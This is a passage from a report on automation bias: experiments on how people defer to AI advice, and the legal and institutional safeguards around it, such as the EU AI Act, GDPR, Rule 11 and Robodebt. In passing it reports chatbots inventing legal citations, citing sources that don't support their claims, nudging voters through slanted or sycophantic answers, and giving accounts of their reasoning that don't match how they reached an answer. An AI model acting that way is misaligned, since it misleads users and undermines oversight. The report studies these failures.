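*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, is more favourable to explanations. It found that AI help improved people's performance more when the system gave an explanation. This is a correlation across studies that also differed in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. The analysis also does not separate right from wrong advice. If the AI systems usually outperformed the people, explanations that made people accept all advice more readily would have produced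 the same result.

Both analyses found that people did better with an AI system than without one, but that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the newer analysis, the shortfall was about a third of a standard deviation. In an experiment described in the 2024 paper, the result depended on how good people were at the task themselves. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system.

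### Stated uncertainty

A system that marks its uncertain answers could direct people's attention to those most likely to be wrong. In an earlier experiment, published in 2024, Kim and several of the same colleagues had an LLM begin some answers to medical questions with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Participants agreed with the LLM less and answered more accurately, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

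Another method is to highlight the words to which the model gave a low probability. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared this with two other measures in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered difficult questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. Half of the advice was wrong. The table covers only cases where they had initially disagreed with the advice:

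| Form of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, though the second drop could have been due to chance. If both figures are correct, and accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, highlighting would help only when more than about 44% of the advice that people disagree with is wrong. The true threshold would be higher, because some participants who accepted wrong advice already had a different wrong answer, so rejecting the advice would not have made them right.

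Highlighting may have worked poorly because a model's uncertainty about which word to use differs from uncertainty about a fact. A model could assign similar probabilities to "about" and "roughly" while assigning a high probability to the wrong number. Participants also rated highlighted advice as less accurate and helpful. However, Bo and colleagues cite an earlier study of information search in which highlighting reduced overreliance, so the method may suit some tasks better than others.

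Good uncertainty estimates would let an office apply a measure only where it is most useful. In the earlier example, suppose that 15 of the system's 20 errors are among the 40 cases where it is least certain. If the measure applied only to those cases and staff responded at the same rates, they would accept 4.5 fewer errors and reject about three more correct outputs. The measure would then be an improvement even if accepting an error and rejecting a correct output were equally harmful.

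### Systems that sometimes give no advice

An uncertain system could also withhold its advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI system that advised them on all of the decisions or only some. When the system was selective, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of its advice, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to compare with their own judgement. Those who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less.

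The system withheld advice at random, and the advice it gave was always sound. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a selective adviser, but not whether they would catch its mistakes. Self-described experts might accept more wrong advice too.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Asking people to give their own answer before they see the system's is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs in 2021 and found that they reduced overreliance, but people liked them less. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that improved appropriate reliance, while several others they reviewed had no effect or made it worse.

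Experiments with LLMs suggest that answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough on its own to prevent uncritical deference. All the participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, yet those who saw ordinary advice accepted 56% of the wrong advice they had initially disagreed with. The students in Jones and colleagues' study also answered first, but many gave up a correct answer after talking to an AI assistant. Writing down an answer can stop people from adopting the system's answer without thinking, but it doesn't help them refute a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

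Bo and colleagues also tried making people work out the system's answer. In the law school questions, the advice argued for an option without naming it. In a second task, where participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, the advice left out the last step of the calculation. In this second task, the share of people who moved toward unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved toward helpful advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. Participants spent much longer on this advice than on ordinary advice. Some may have ignored it because finishing the calculation was too much trouble.

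### Prompts to reflect

A prompt can also make people examine a longer piece of work, such as a report or a set of minutes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an experiment in which 214 people reviewed five AI-written drafts and the plans behind them. The researchers planted errors in three of the plans and carried them into the drafts. One prompt asked participants what the AI system had assumed in a step of its plan. Another asked what would happen if the most important step failed. Some participants saw both prompts and others saw neither.

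People who saw the prompt about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who saw the what-if prompt accepted the most. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no prompt. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, ranked the four groups by accuracy in the reverse order. It also reversed which tasks appeared easier, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong responses in one of the analyses. Until they explain the discrepancy, the experiment gives little reason to use either prompt.

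### Links to sources

Links to sources can make answers easier to check because users don't have to search for evidence themselves. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding sources to answers without explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten points and raised acceptance of right ones by about six. No other intervention in that experiment had both effects. Adding sources to answers that already had explanations had smaller effects in the same directions.

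Each participant saw four answers with sources, but 189 of the 308 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw the links but didn't open them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so opening the sources may not have caused the whole difference. They also took about twice as long, and most still gave the wrong answer.

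But when Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links to sources raised participants' average confidence in their own answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Some participants wrote that sources made an answer seem more credible, and others said that a lack of sources made them suspicious.

These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but chatbots in everyday use sometimes cite pages that do not support their claims, as the EBU's audit found. Such a link could make a wrong answer more credible to the many people who never open it. People may also feel no need to look further. *The Decision to Verify* cites a study of consumer research in which people using an LLM-based search tool tended to accept the first answer they received, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low.

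### Warnings, AI labels and disclosure

The simplest measure Bo and colleagues tested was a sentence reminding people to verify the advice. On the law school questions, it reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 44% without reducing acceptance of right advice. It was the only measure that significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice, but the researchers made many comparisons, and this result only just passed the usual threshold for significance. The reminder didn't significantly improve that balance in the estimation task.

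The reminder was also the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so people could not use it to identify which advice to doubt. It could help only by making them read more carefully. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time, and their participants saw it only four times.

A label saying that AI wrote a text gives readers even less information about whether the text is true. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages changed opinions by an average of 9.74 points. The labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved or how accurate people thought the message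 was, although nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it.

A reader who finds an argument good has little reason to reject it after learning who wrote it, so this result does not necessarily show carelessness. A label could matter more when readers rely on the supposed author's authority, as when a judge trusts a citation because a lawyer signed the brief.

Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them doesn't prevent persuasion either. Participants in the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments knew the chatbot's purpose, and many still moved toward the candidate it promoted. Those experiments had no comparison group that was unaware of the purpose, so they can't show how much disclosure reduced the effect. The experiment in which ChatGPT corrected economic misconceptions suggests that a more specific warning could reduce persuasion more, because ChatGPT was less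 persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. But that suspicion helped preserve false beliefs, and a political party could exploit this by accusing an accurate chatbot of bias.

### Training

Training could help people recognise when a system is likely to fail, but the evidence is mixed. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues taught participants about automation bias before a simulated flight. The participants then followed fewer wrong instructions from the automated system, but were just as likely to miss problems it had failed to report. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their later review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

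In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases with advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Doctors whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases had an average diagnostic accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice contained no errors. Training therefore did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice, but the study had no untrained group, so it could not show whether training had helped.

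The trial of JudgeGPT compared different kinds of training but did not compare their effects on how often judges accepted wrong answers. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. The missing evidence matters because someone can be aware of the bias and still be unable to tell which of 60 recommendations is wrong.

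### A second opinion or an opposing argument

A second adviser can raise objections the user has not considered. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Zhuoran Lu and colleagues found that always showing people a second opinion, whether from another person or another AI model, reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. Letting people choose when to ask for another person's opinion reduced overreliance in some cases without increasing underreliance.

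In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two LLMs argue for different answers to questions about stories that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. They also did better than judges who heard from only one LLM, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

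Unlike stated uncertainty and labels, debate gives people a specific reason to doubt a persuasive argument. But this experiment was unusually favourable to debate, because every question had one right answer and a program marked which quotations really came from the story, so the judge would notice if an LLM invented evidence. In a dispute about rent control, both sides could cite studies that the listener has no time to read. Two models trained on similar text may also share a mistake, in which case the debate would not reveal it.

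Adding a second person does not always reduce uncritical deference. In Skitka and colleagues' simulated flights, two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions and to miss problems that the system did not report. Nobody had asked the second person to argue against the system. A supervisor who signs off a colleague's work may be in a similar position and assume that the colleague has already checked it.

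### Rewards, workload and time

People make more effort to check when they are rewarded for accuracy. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost stopped participants from saying they did not know the answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants sought less advice, admitted ignorance somewhat more often and gave more accurate answers. Although the reward only partly reversed the effect, it was small compared with what an official might lose by making a serious mistake.

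An office that rewards staff for closing cases quickly encourages the opposite behaviour. None of the LLM experiments described here tested a remedy on officials with a quota to meet. Kim and colleagues paid a fixed fee, so their participants could earn more per hour by hurrying, but nobody was waiting for them to finish. Bo and colleagues paid a small bonus for right answers. A measure that adds two minutes to each case may work well under those conditions but fail when staff have four minutes per case, as the attorneys in Los Angeles do.

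The experiments were also short. Bo and colleagues' participants typically finished in under ten minutes, Kim and colleagues' participants took about 15, and the people reviewing AI-written drafts took about an hour. Over months, officials might stop noticing a warning or learn to click through a prompt without reading it. They might also get better at recognising the system's typical mistakes, particularly if someone tells them which of their decisions were wrong.

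Some evidence suggests that the burden of checking grows with repetition. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, self-described experts accepted less of the advice as the session went on, even though it was always sound. Wolczynski and colleagues also cite a study of radiologists in which specialists in two of three departments stopped using AI recommendations because they were too demanding to evaluate. A measure that requires even more checking could lead some professionals to ignore the system even when it is right.

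A longer trial could randomly assign some offices to use a measure to reduce deference and others to work as usual, then compare them after one month and after six. Planting errors in live cases could harm claimants, so researchers could add closed cases with known answers to the normal workload. They would need to count both the right recommendations that staff rejected and the wrong ones that staff accepted, and record how long each case took under the office's usual targets.

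## Legal and institutional safeguards

Unlike a warning on a screen, a rule can settle who has to prove a disputed claim, who pays for a mistake, and whether an office may use an AI system at all. Many existing rules do less and mainly require a person to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places heavy duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 binds providers, the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who do this must be able to:

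- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities. Separate checks can catch more false matches. If each checker misses 20% of them and their errors are independent, 4% get past both, compared with 20% if the second checker simply trusts the first. The Act does not require a second person for systems that advise judges or benefits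 officers.

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that the provider is the right party to bear the duty. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the office that uses the system decides how many cases each official handles and how long they have for each. Article 26 requires these offices, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read Article 26 together with Article 14 and make deployers responsible for automation bias too.

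The duty will also be hard to enforce. One wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias, because a careful official can make the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators to depend on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the records. Time stamps might show, for example, that an official approved each file within eight seconds, which is too fast to have read it. Court cases are harder still, because the only way to establish that a judgment was wrong is to obtain another judgment.

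A provider might try to comply with the Act by just adding a sentence to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with what works. They suggest that the best safeguard might be to test each oversight arrangement experimentally, but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive. They also note that the Act covers over-reliance on AI advice but not excessive rejection of it. A provider could therefore comply by making staff distrust every recommendation, which would harm people when staff rejected correct ones.

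### Which systems the Act covers

The Act lists high-risk uses in its Annex III. One entry, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers systems intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples:

| Tool used by a court | Classification |
|---|---|
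| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Reads the facts of a case and selects relevant precedents | High-risk |
| Finds cases by keyword or area of law | Not high-risk |
| Builds a timeline of events from the evidence | Not high-risk |
| Sorts new claims by type | Exempt, unless it also recommends whether to admit them |
| Improves the style of a judge's own draft | Exempt |

The timeline is the most doubtful of these. The Commission reasons that such a tool organises evidence without evaluating it. But software that leaves a payment out of a timeline could change how a judge understands a contract dispute, and the omission would be hard to notice.

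The classification also depends on what the provider intends the system to be used for. ChatGPT was a general product that OpenAI had not designed for courts, so the high-risk rules would probably not have applied to it when the intern in New Jersey used it for a judge's research, even though its errors reached a published opinion.

Another entry covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), an analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that voters must also be directly exposed to the system's output. Nobody has to prove that the system changed any votes. A campaign's persuasive chatbot and an application that matches voters to parties both qualify, but a tool that drafts slogans for a party to review and distribute does not.

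This test fits the experiments in which researchers told a chatbot to argue for a candidate, but it fits much less well with those on slanted and sycophantic answers, which could influence voters without anyone intending it. EPD reads the draft as covering a general chatbot that lacks safeguards against giving voting advice, but says the guidelines should make this clearer and specify which safeguards are enough. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

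Annex III of the EU AI Act includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. However, the Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered Australia's Robodebt scheme or the UK Post Office's Horizon system.

Even a listed system can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The provider makes this assessment itself before selling the system. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool designed only to support a human decision can still determine it if the human follows the tool without thinking.

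### When the duties apply

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. The main European rules are now:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
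| AI Act, Article 14: design for human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 26: competent people to do the overseeing | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 50: disclosure of AI systems and content | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2026, with some extra time for marking by existing systems |
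| GDPR, Article 22: limits on solely automated decisions | Organisations that use personal data | 25 May 2018 |

Systems on the market before the December 2027 date come under the high-risk rules only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards. A private company could therefore keep using an unaltered system without these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design stays the same, and the original Act gave them until August 2030.

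Article 50 addresses deception about who or what is speaking. Providers must tell people when they are talking to an AI system and add machine-readable marks to generated content, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) points out that fraudsters are the least likely to use a label. In the experiment described earlier, AI labels did not make messages significantly less persuasive. The exception for reviewed text may do more good than the labels, because it gives publishers a reason to make a named person responsible for what they publish.

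### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make decisions worse when they override it. He adds that the policies can do harm, because a government can defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who checks it, then blame that official when the system fails.

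Evidence from courts and benefit offices supports much of this. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and staff involvement did not prevent false fraud accusations in Michigan. But the judge in Dane County seems to have been right to frequently reject the tool's advice. Green's claim is therefore too broad, but it is a good reason not to assume that oversight works.

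Lange argues for human oversight on the ground that a person may know something the system does not. This suggests that oversight is worth having when the official has information the system lacks. An official who has visited a shop, for example, can add to a computer's assessment of it. If she has seen only the score and the data behind it, she usually can't, and requiring her signature gives the public little protection.

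Another reply is that people need someone who can hear their objections, even if that person rarely improves on the algorithm's average accuracy. This is a good argument for effective appeals, but a weaker one for having an official approve every decision in advance.

Green proposes institutional oversight rather than removing people and leaving the algorithms alone. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. This would move the burden from the officials who use the algorithm to the managers who chose it.

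Canada has adopted part of this approach. Under a federal directive, departments must complete and publish an impact assessment before they use an automated decision system. Systems with a greater potential impact need outside review, and at the two highest impact levels a person must make the final decision. But departments fill in the assessment themselves, and no public vote or approval follows. The main objection to Green's proposal is that agencies could treat it as paperwork too. Robodebt, for example, went through a formal Cabinet process, but the proposal officials submitted was misleading.

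### The duty to read what one cites

American courts could already punish lawyers for citing invented cases under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule applies to anyone who files a document in a federal civil case, with or without a lawyer. By signing the document, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. A court can penalize violations heavily enough to deter others.

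In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York applied Rule 11 to a lawyer who had cited a nonexistent case supplied by ChatGPT. It held that the rule requires lawyers, at the very least, to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist. The court referred the lawyer for possible discipline and ordered her to give her client a copy of the decision.

The duty is easy to understand and takes little effort to obey. It applies however the error arose, so a lawyer cannot escape it by blaming an assistant or a program. But someone has to check whether lawyers comply, and the lawyer in *Flycatcher* kept filing false citations after several warnings. There is no good measure of how many lawyers the duty has deterred.

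In 2025, the High Court in London considered two cases together in *Ayinde v Haringey*. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools. The court warned that lawyers who cite false material could face penalties ranging from public criticism to proceedings for contempt of court. It also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent such citations, which matters because a junior lawyer may lack the time or database access to check sources properly.

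Some judges also require disclosure. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas ordered lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against traditional sources. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar rule for its own cases, but abandoned it in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing duties were enough.

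Disclosure of AI use can help a busy judge decide where to look for invented cases. However, many legal databases now include AI features, and lawyers may not know whether they have used one. Federal judges gave contradictory answers to a similar question in the survey described earlier. A certificate that a person has read every cited case would be more useful, because it applies equally to errors unrelated to AI.

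### Guidance for judges

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure doesn't bind judges. The judiciary of England and Wales first issued guidance on AI in December 2023 and has since updated it. The guidance tells judges and their staff that they are personally responsible for everything issued in their name. It advises them not to use chatbots to find new legal information they cannot verify, but accepts that AI can help with tasks such as summarising text.

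This guidance addresses the problem in the New Jersey and Mississippi courts, where staff used AI tools and the judges signed the result. But it is only guidance, and a litigant will seldom find out whether a judge followed it. It also says that judges are not generally obliged to describe the research behind a judgment. Judge Newsom published the questions he asked chatbots about "landscaping", so lawyers could criticise them. An English judge could ask the same questions without telling anyone.

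In December 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, published guidelines for courts on using AI. The guidelines set out 15 principles for judges and the organisations that run courts, but they are not binding. UNESCO wrote them in response to its earlier survey of people working in justice systems, in which 44% had used AI tools for work but only 9% said their organisation had given them guidelines or training. The trial of JudgeGPT suggests that training can change what judges ask a chatbot to do, but it is unknown whether written guidelines alone can do the same.

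### Who has to prove that a machine is right

American courts normally require expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, but a party can sometimes offer a machine's output without an expert. If an insurer submits a program's estimate, based on a shaky video, that a car was traveling at 58 miles an hour, nobody at the trial may be able to explain how the program reached that figure.

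The committee that drafts the Federal Rules of Evidence has proposed Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the standard for expert testimony. The party offering the evidence would need to show that the program probably had enough data, used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the facts of the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

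Rule 707 is still a proposal. The committee published it for comment in August 2025, and the comment period closed in February 2026. It also needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, after which Congress has time to block it. It could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

Critics fear that proposed Rule 707 would encourage parties to offer complicated software without an expert who could be questioned about it. They also ask where the line between simple and complicated instruments lies. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply to bail or sentencing, so the rule would not help a federal defendant in a position like that of Eric Loomis, who could not examine the formula behind his risk score.

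English criminal courts still presume that computers work properly, as they did in the Horizon cases. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing this presumption. It wanted to avoid disrupting cases that depend on routine digital material, such as text messages or breath-test readings.

A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall had already proposed a compromise. The party relying on a computer record would first disclose basic information about the system, including its known errors and how its owner manages them. If the disclosure raised doubts, or the party couldn't provide it, the party would have to prove the system was reliable enough for the purpose.

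Requiring prosecutors to disclose a system's records seems better than either extreme. For a standard breath-testing device, the service records could be enough. The Post Office would have had to disclose a list of Horizon's faults, and sub-postmasters could then have looked for one that matched their losses. But software companies may keep poor records, or disclose thousands of pages that a defendant cannot afford to have an expert read.

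### Notice, reasons and appeal

People can contest an automated decision only if they know about it and understand the grounds. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires officials to give welfare recipients notice, reasons and a hearing before stopping their benefits.

Due process rights can limit the use of secret formulas, as a dispute in Houston shows. The school district used a company's software to score teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. The teachers could not reproduce the calculations because the company treated them as trade secrets. In 2017 a federal court allowed their due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check for mistakes. The district settled and agreed not to use unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers. A similar argument had failed in Wisconsin the year before, in State v. Loomis.

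In France, a public body that uses an algorithm to make a decision about a person must tell them so and, on request, explain the algorithm's main rules. The Constitutional Council held in 2018 that a public body may not rely solely on an algorithm if it cannot explain in detail how the system reached its result. This bars sole reliance on systems that revise their own rules without the body's control. The restriction addresses opacity directly, but it also excludes some systems that might be more accurate.

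A right of appeal does little for people who never use it. Suppose a government sends out 1,000 wrong debt notices, and only 6% of people respond, as in the Los Angeles debt cases. If everyone who responds wins, the government cancels 60 debts and still collects or pursues the other 940. Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS system were especially harmful because they treated a failure to respond as evidence against the person. Requiring the government to find positive proof before it raises a debt would protect those 940 people as well.

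The Robodebt royal commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to review, that departments explain in plain language when they use automation, and that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit such systems. The Australian government accepted these recommendations at least in principle. These measures would have made Robodebt's income averaging easier to discover, but some officials already knew about it, so the auditor would also need the power to stop a scheme.

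### Limits on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan, if those decisions are based solely on automated processing. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, provided there are safeguards such as the chance to contest the result.

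Organisations might try to avoid the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve each result. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. SCHUFA argued that banks made the lending decisions. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The test is what actually determined the outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make a solely automated decision under the GDPR.

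This makes the experiments on deference legally relevant. A bank could test whether a score is decisive by having its employees decide a sample of applications before seeing the score. Without such a test, a court has to infer how much employees depend on the score from the bank's procedures and from how often their decisions agree with it, and a high agreement rate would not prove that the score was decisive.

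In a 2025 ruling about the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A copy of the formula is not enough if an ordinary person could not understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must let a regulator or court weigh the competing interests.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more solely automated decisions than the original GDPR did, though people can still ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Supporters argue that the old rule discouraged useful automation. Under the new rule, protection depends more on people appealing decisions, which they may not do.

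### Published registers and checks on reports

A public register lists the systems a government uses. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies are expected to publish what each tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. In 2024, the government made the standard compulsory for central departments through policy, not legislation. By January 2025, the government had published only 33 records, and a parliamentary committee criticised the slow progress.

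Registers address secrecy and could help claimants, journalists and researchers ask better questions, but only if someone reads them. A department describing its own tool may also leave out the problem that matters. The public would have learned very little from a register entry for Robodebt that mentioned "income matching".

Consultants' reports need a different check. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers departments model contract clauses for controlling how suppliers use AI. A buyer can require a supplier to disclose its use of AI, but Deloitte paid a refund for its report on the jobseeker system only after an outside researcher had read the references.

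A department could do some of this itself quickly. South Africa's draft AI policy had at least six false references among its 67. An official who looked up ten at random would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one false reference, and looking up 20 would have raised the chance to 89%. Checking 20 would take 40 minutes at two minutes each, and finding one invented reference would justify checking the rest.

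This test detects only sources that do not exist. Someone has to read a real article to learn whether it supports the claim, and someone should read a policy's most important references even if all the others are sound. HHS cited only seven articles for its "body literacy" requirement, so an official could have read every one before the department published the requirement.

### Standards for AI systems as sources of knowledge

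All these safeguards apply to people who use automated claims, but other proposals would change the systems that produce those claims. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google, proposes that AI systems should have to reach an agreed level of competence in a subject, in tests supervised by experts, before companies deploy them widely. A system would have to distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, and explain why experts disagree about an open question.

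The paper also proposes making systems' claims easier to refute. On request, a system would list its evidence, show how it weighed conflicting sources and state what would make its conclusion false. For example, a chatbot that told a tenant her rent increase was lawful might add that the increase would be unlawful if her lease fixed the rent for a year. She could then check her lease, whereas an ordinary explanation often gives her nothing specific to check.

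These proposals are not binding, and they come from researchers at a company that would have to follow them. The researchers acknowledge that current models can give a plausible account of their reasoning that does not match how they reached the answer. They also propose records that trace each piece of content to the systems and people behind it, but warn that such records could be used for surveillance. Competence tests would also be difficult in practice because a general chatbot answers questions on thousands of subjects and companies replace the models every few months.

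### Explicit norms for weighing evidence

Loi (2026) argues in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that developers should also write down norms for how models judge the credibility of sources, as some already do for ethical behaviour. His evidence includes a preregistered study that collected 2,976 ratings of short political arguments, in which only the organisation named as each text's source varied.

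OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average score of 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. For a civil-rights argument, the scores were 0.72 and 0.74. A fixed preference for College Republicans would have raised both arguments' scores by the same amount. Loi suggests that the model marked down the first argument because it was an unlikely one for an anti-war group to make, although the study could not rule out other explanations. Two of the six systems tested showed no effect above the study's threshold for a notable difference.

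Loi thinks the simplest remedy, making models ignore the source, is right for a mathematical proof, which anyone can check, but wrong for claims that depend on trust. If a tobacco executive admits that smoking is harmful, the admission may deserve extra weight because it goes against his interests. Loi wants models to judge separately how good the argument is, how credible the source is, and whether the source really said it. In the explanations he read, doubts about whether a group would say something had lowered the score for the argument itself.

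Loi proposes eight principles, including showing the reasons for a judgement, expressing suitable confidence and representing disagreements fairly. One objection is that a model's expectations about a group may be stereotypes, so he wants these expectations to rest on documented commitments and track records. Another objection is that two systems could follow the same principles and reach different conclusions, so an auditor could not enforce the principles by checking answers alone. Nobody has yet shown that adopting them would make a model's judgements more accurate.

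OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, both public, discuss honesty and respect for users' ability to reach their own conclusions. Outsiders can cite these documents to criticise a model that behaves differently, but the companies can change them.

### Independent audits of slant and persuasion

The European Broadcasting Union has called for ongoing independent monitoring of AI assistants after its audit of their news answers. The BBC's second test found fewer problems than its first, but companies had released new models between the two, so the audits may not have caused the improvement.

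The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and public debate, and to undergo independent yearly audits. These duties apply to services that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot's search function can meet the definition of a search engine, but legislators did not have conversations in mind when they wrote the law. To audit persuasion, auditors would need to recruit people and measure their opinions before and after a conversation with the chatbot, which costs much more than grading its answers.

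Companies have little obligation to run such tests themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its main safety framework and said it would handle the problem through other policies.

The US government has tried to control political slant in LLMs through its purchases. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It binds companies only through their contracts with agencies, but it could also affect the models they sell to everyone else, because a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. The main objection is that the order lets officials decide what counts as neutral, and it singles out ideas about diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to accuracy. A government that can reward companies for their chatbots' answers gains some of the epistemic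 power that the order is supposed to limit. Independent auditors who publish their questions and grading would be easier to challenge than officials.

### Using several systems

A user or an office can also compare answers from different models. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that when two trusted systems disagree, a third could examine their evidence and record how it decided between them. Users would then see disagreements that they would miss if they read only one fluent answer.

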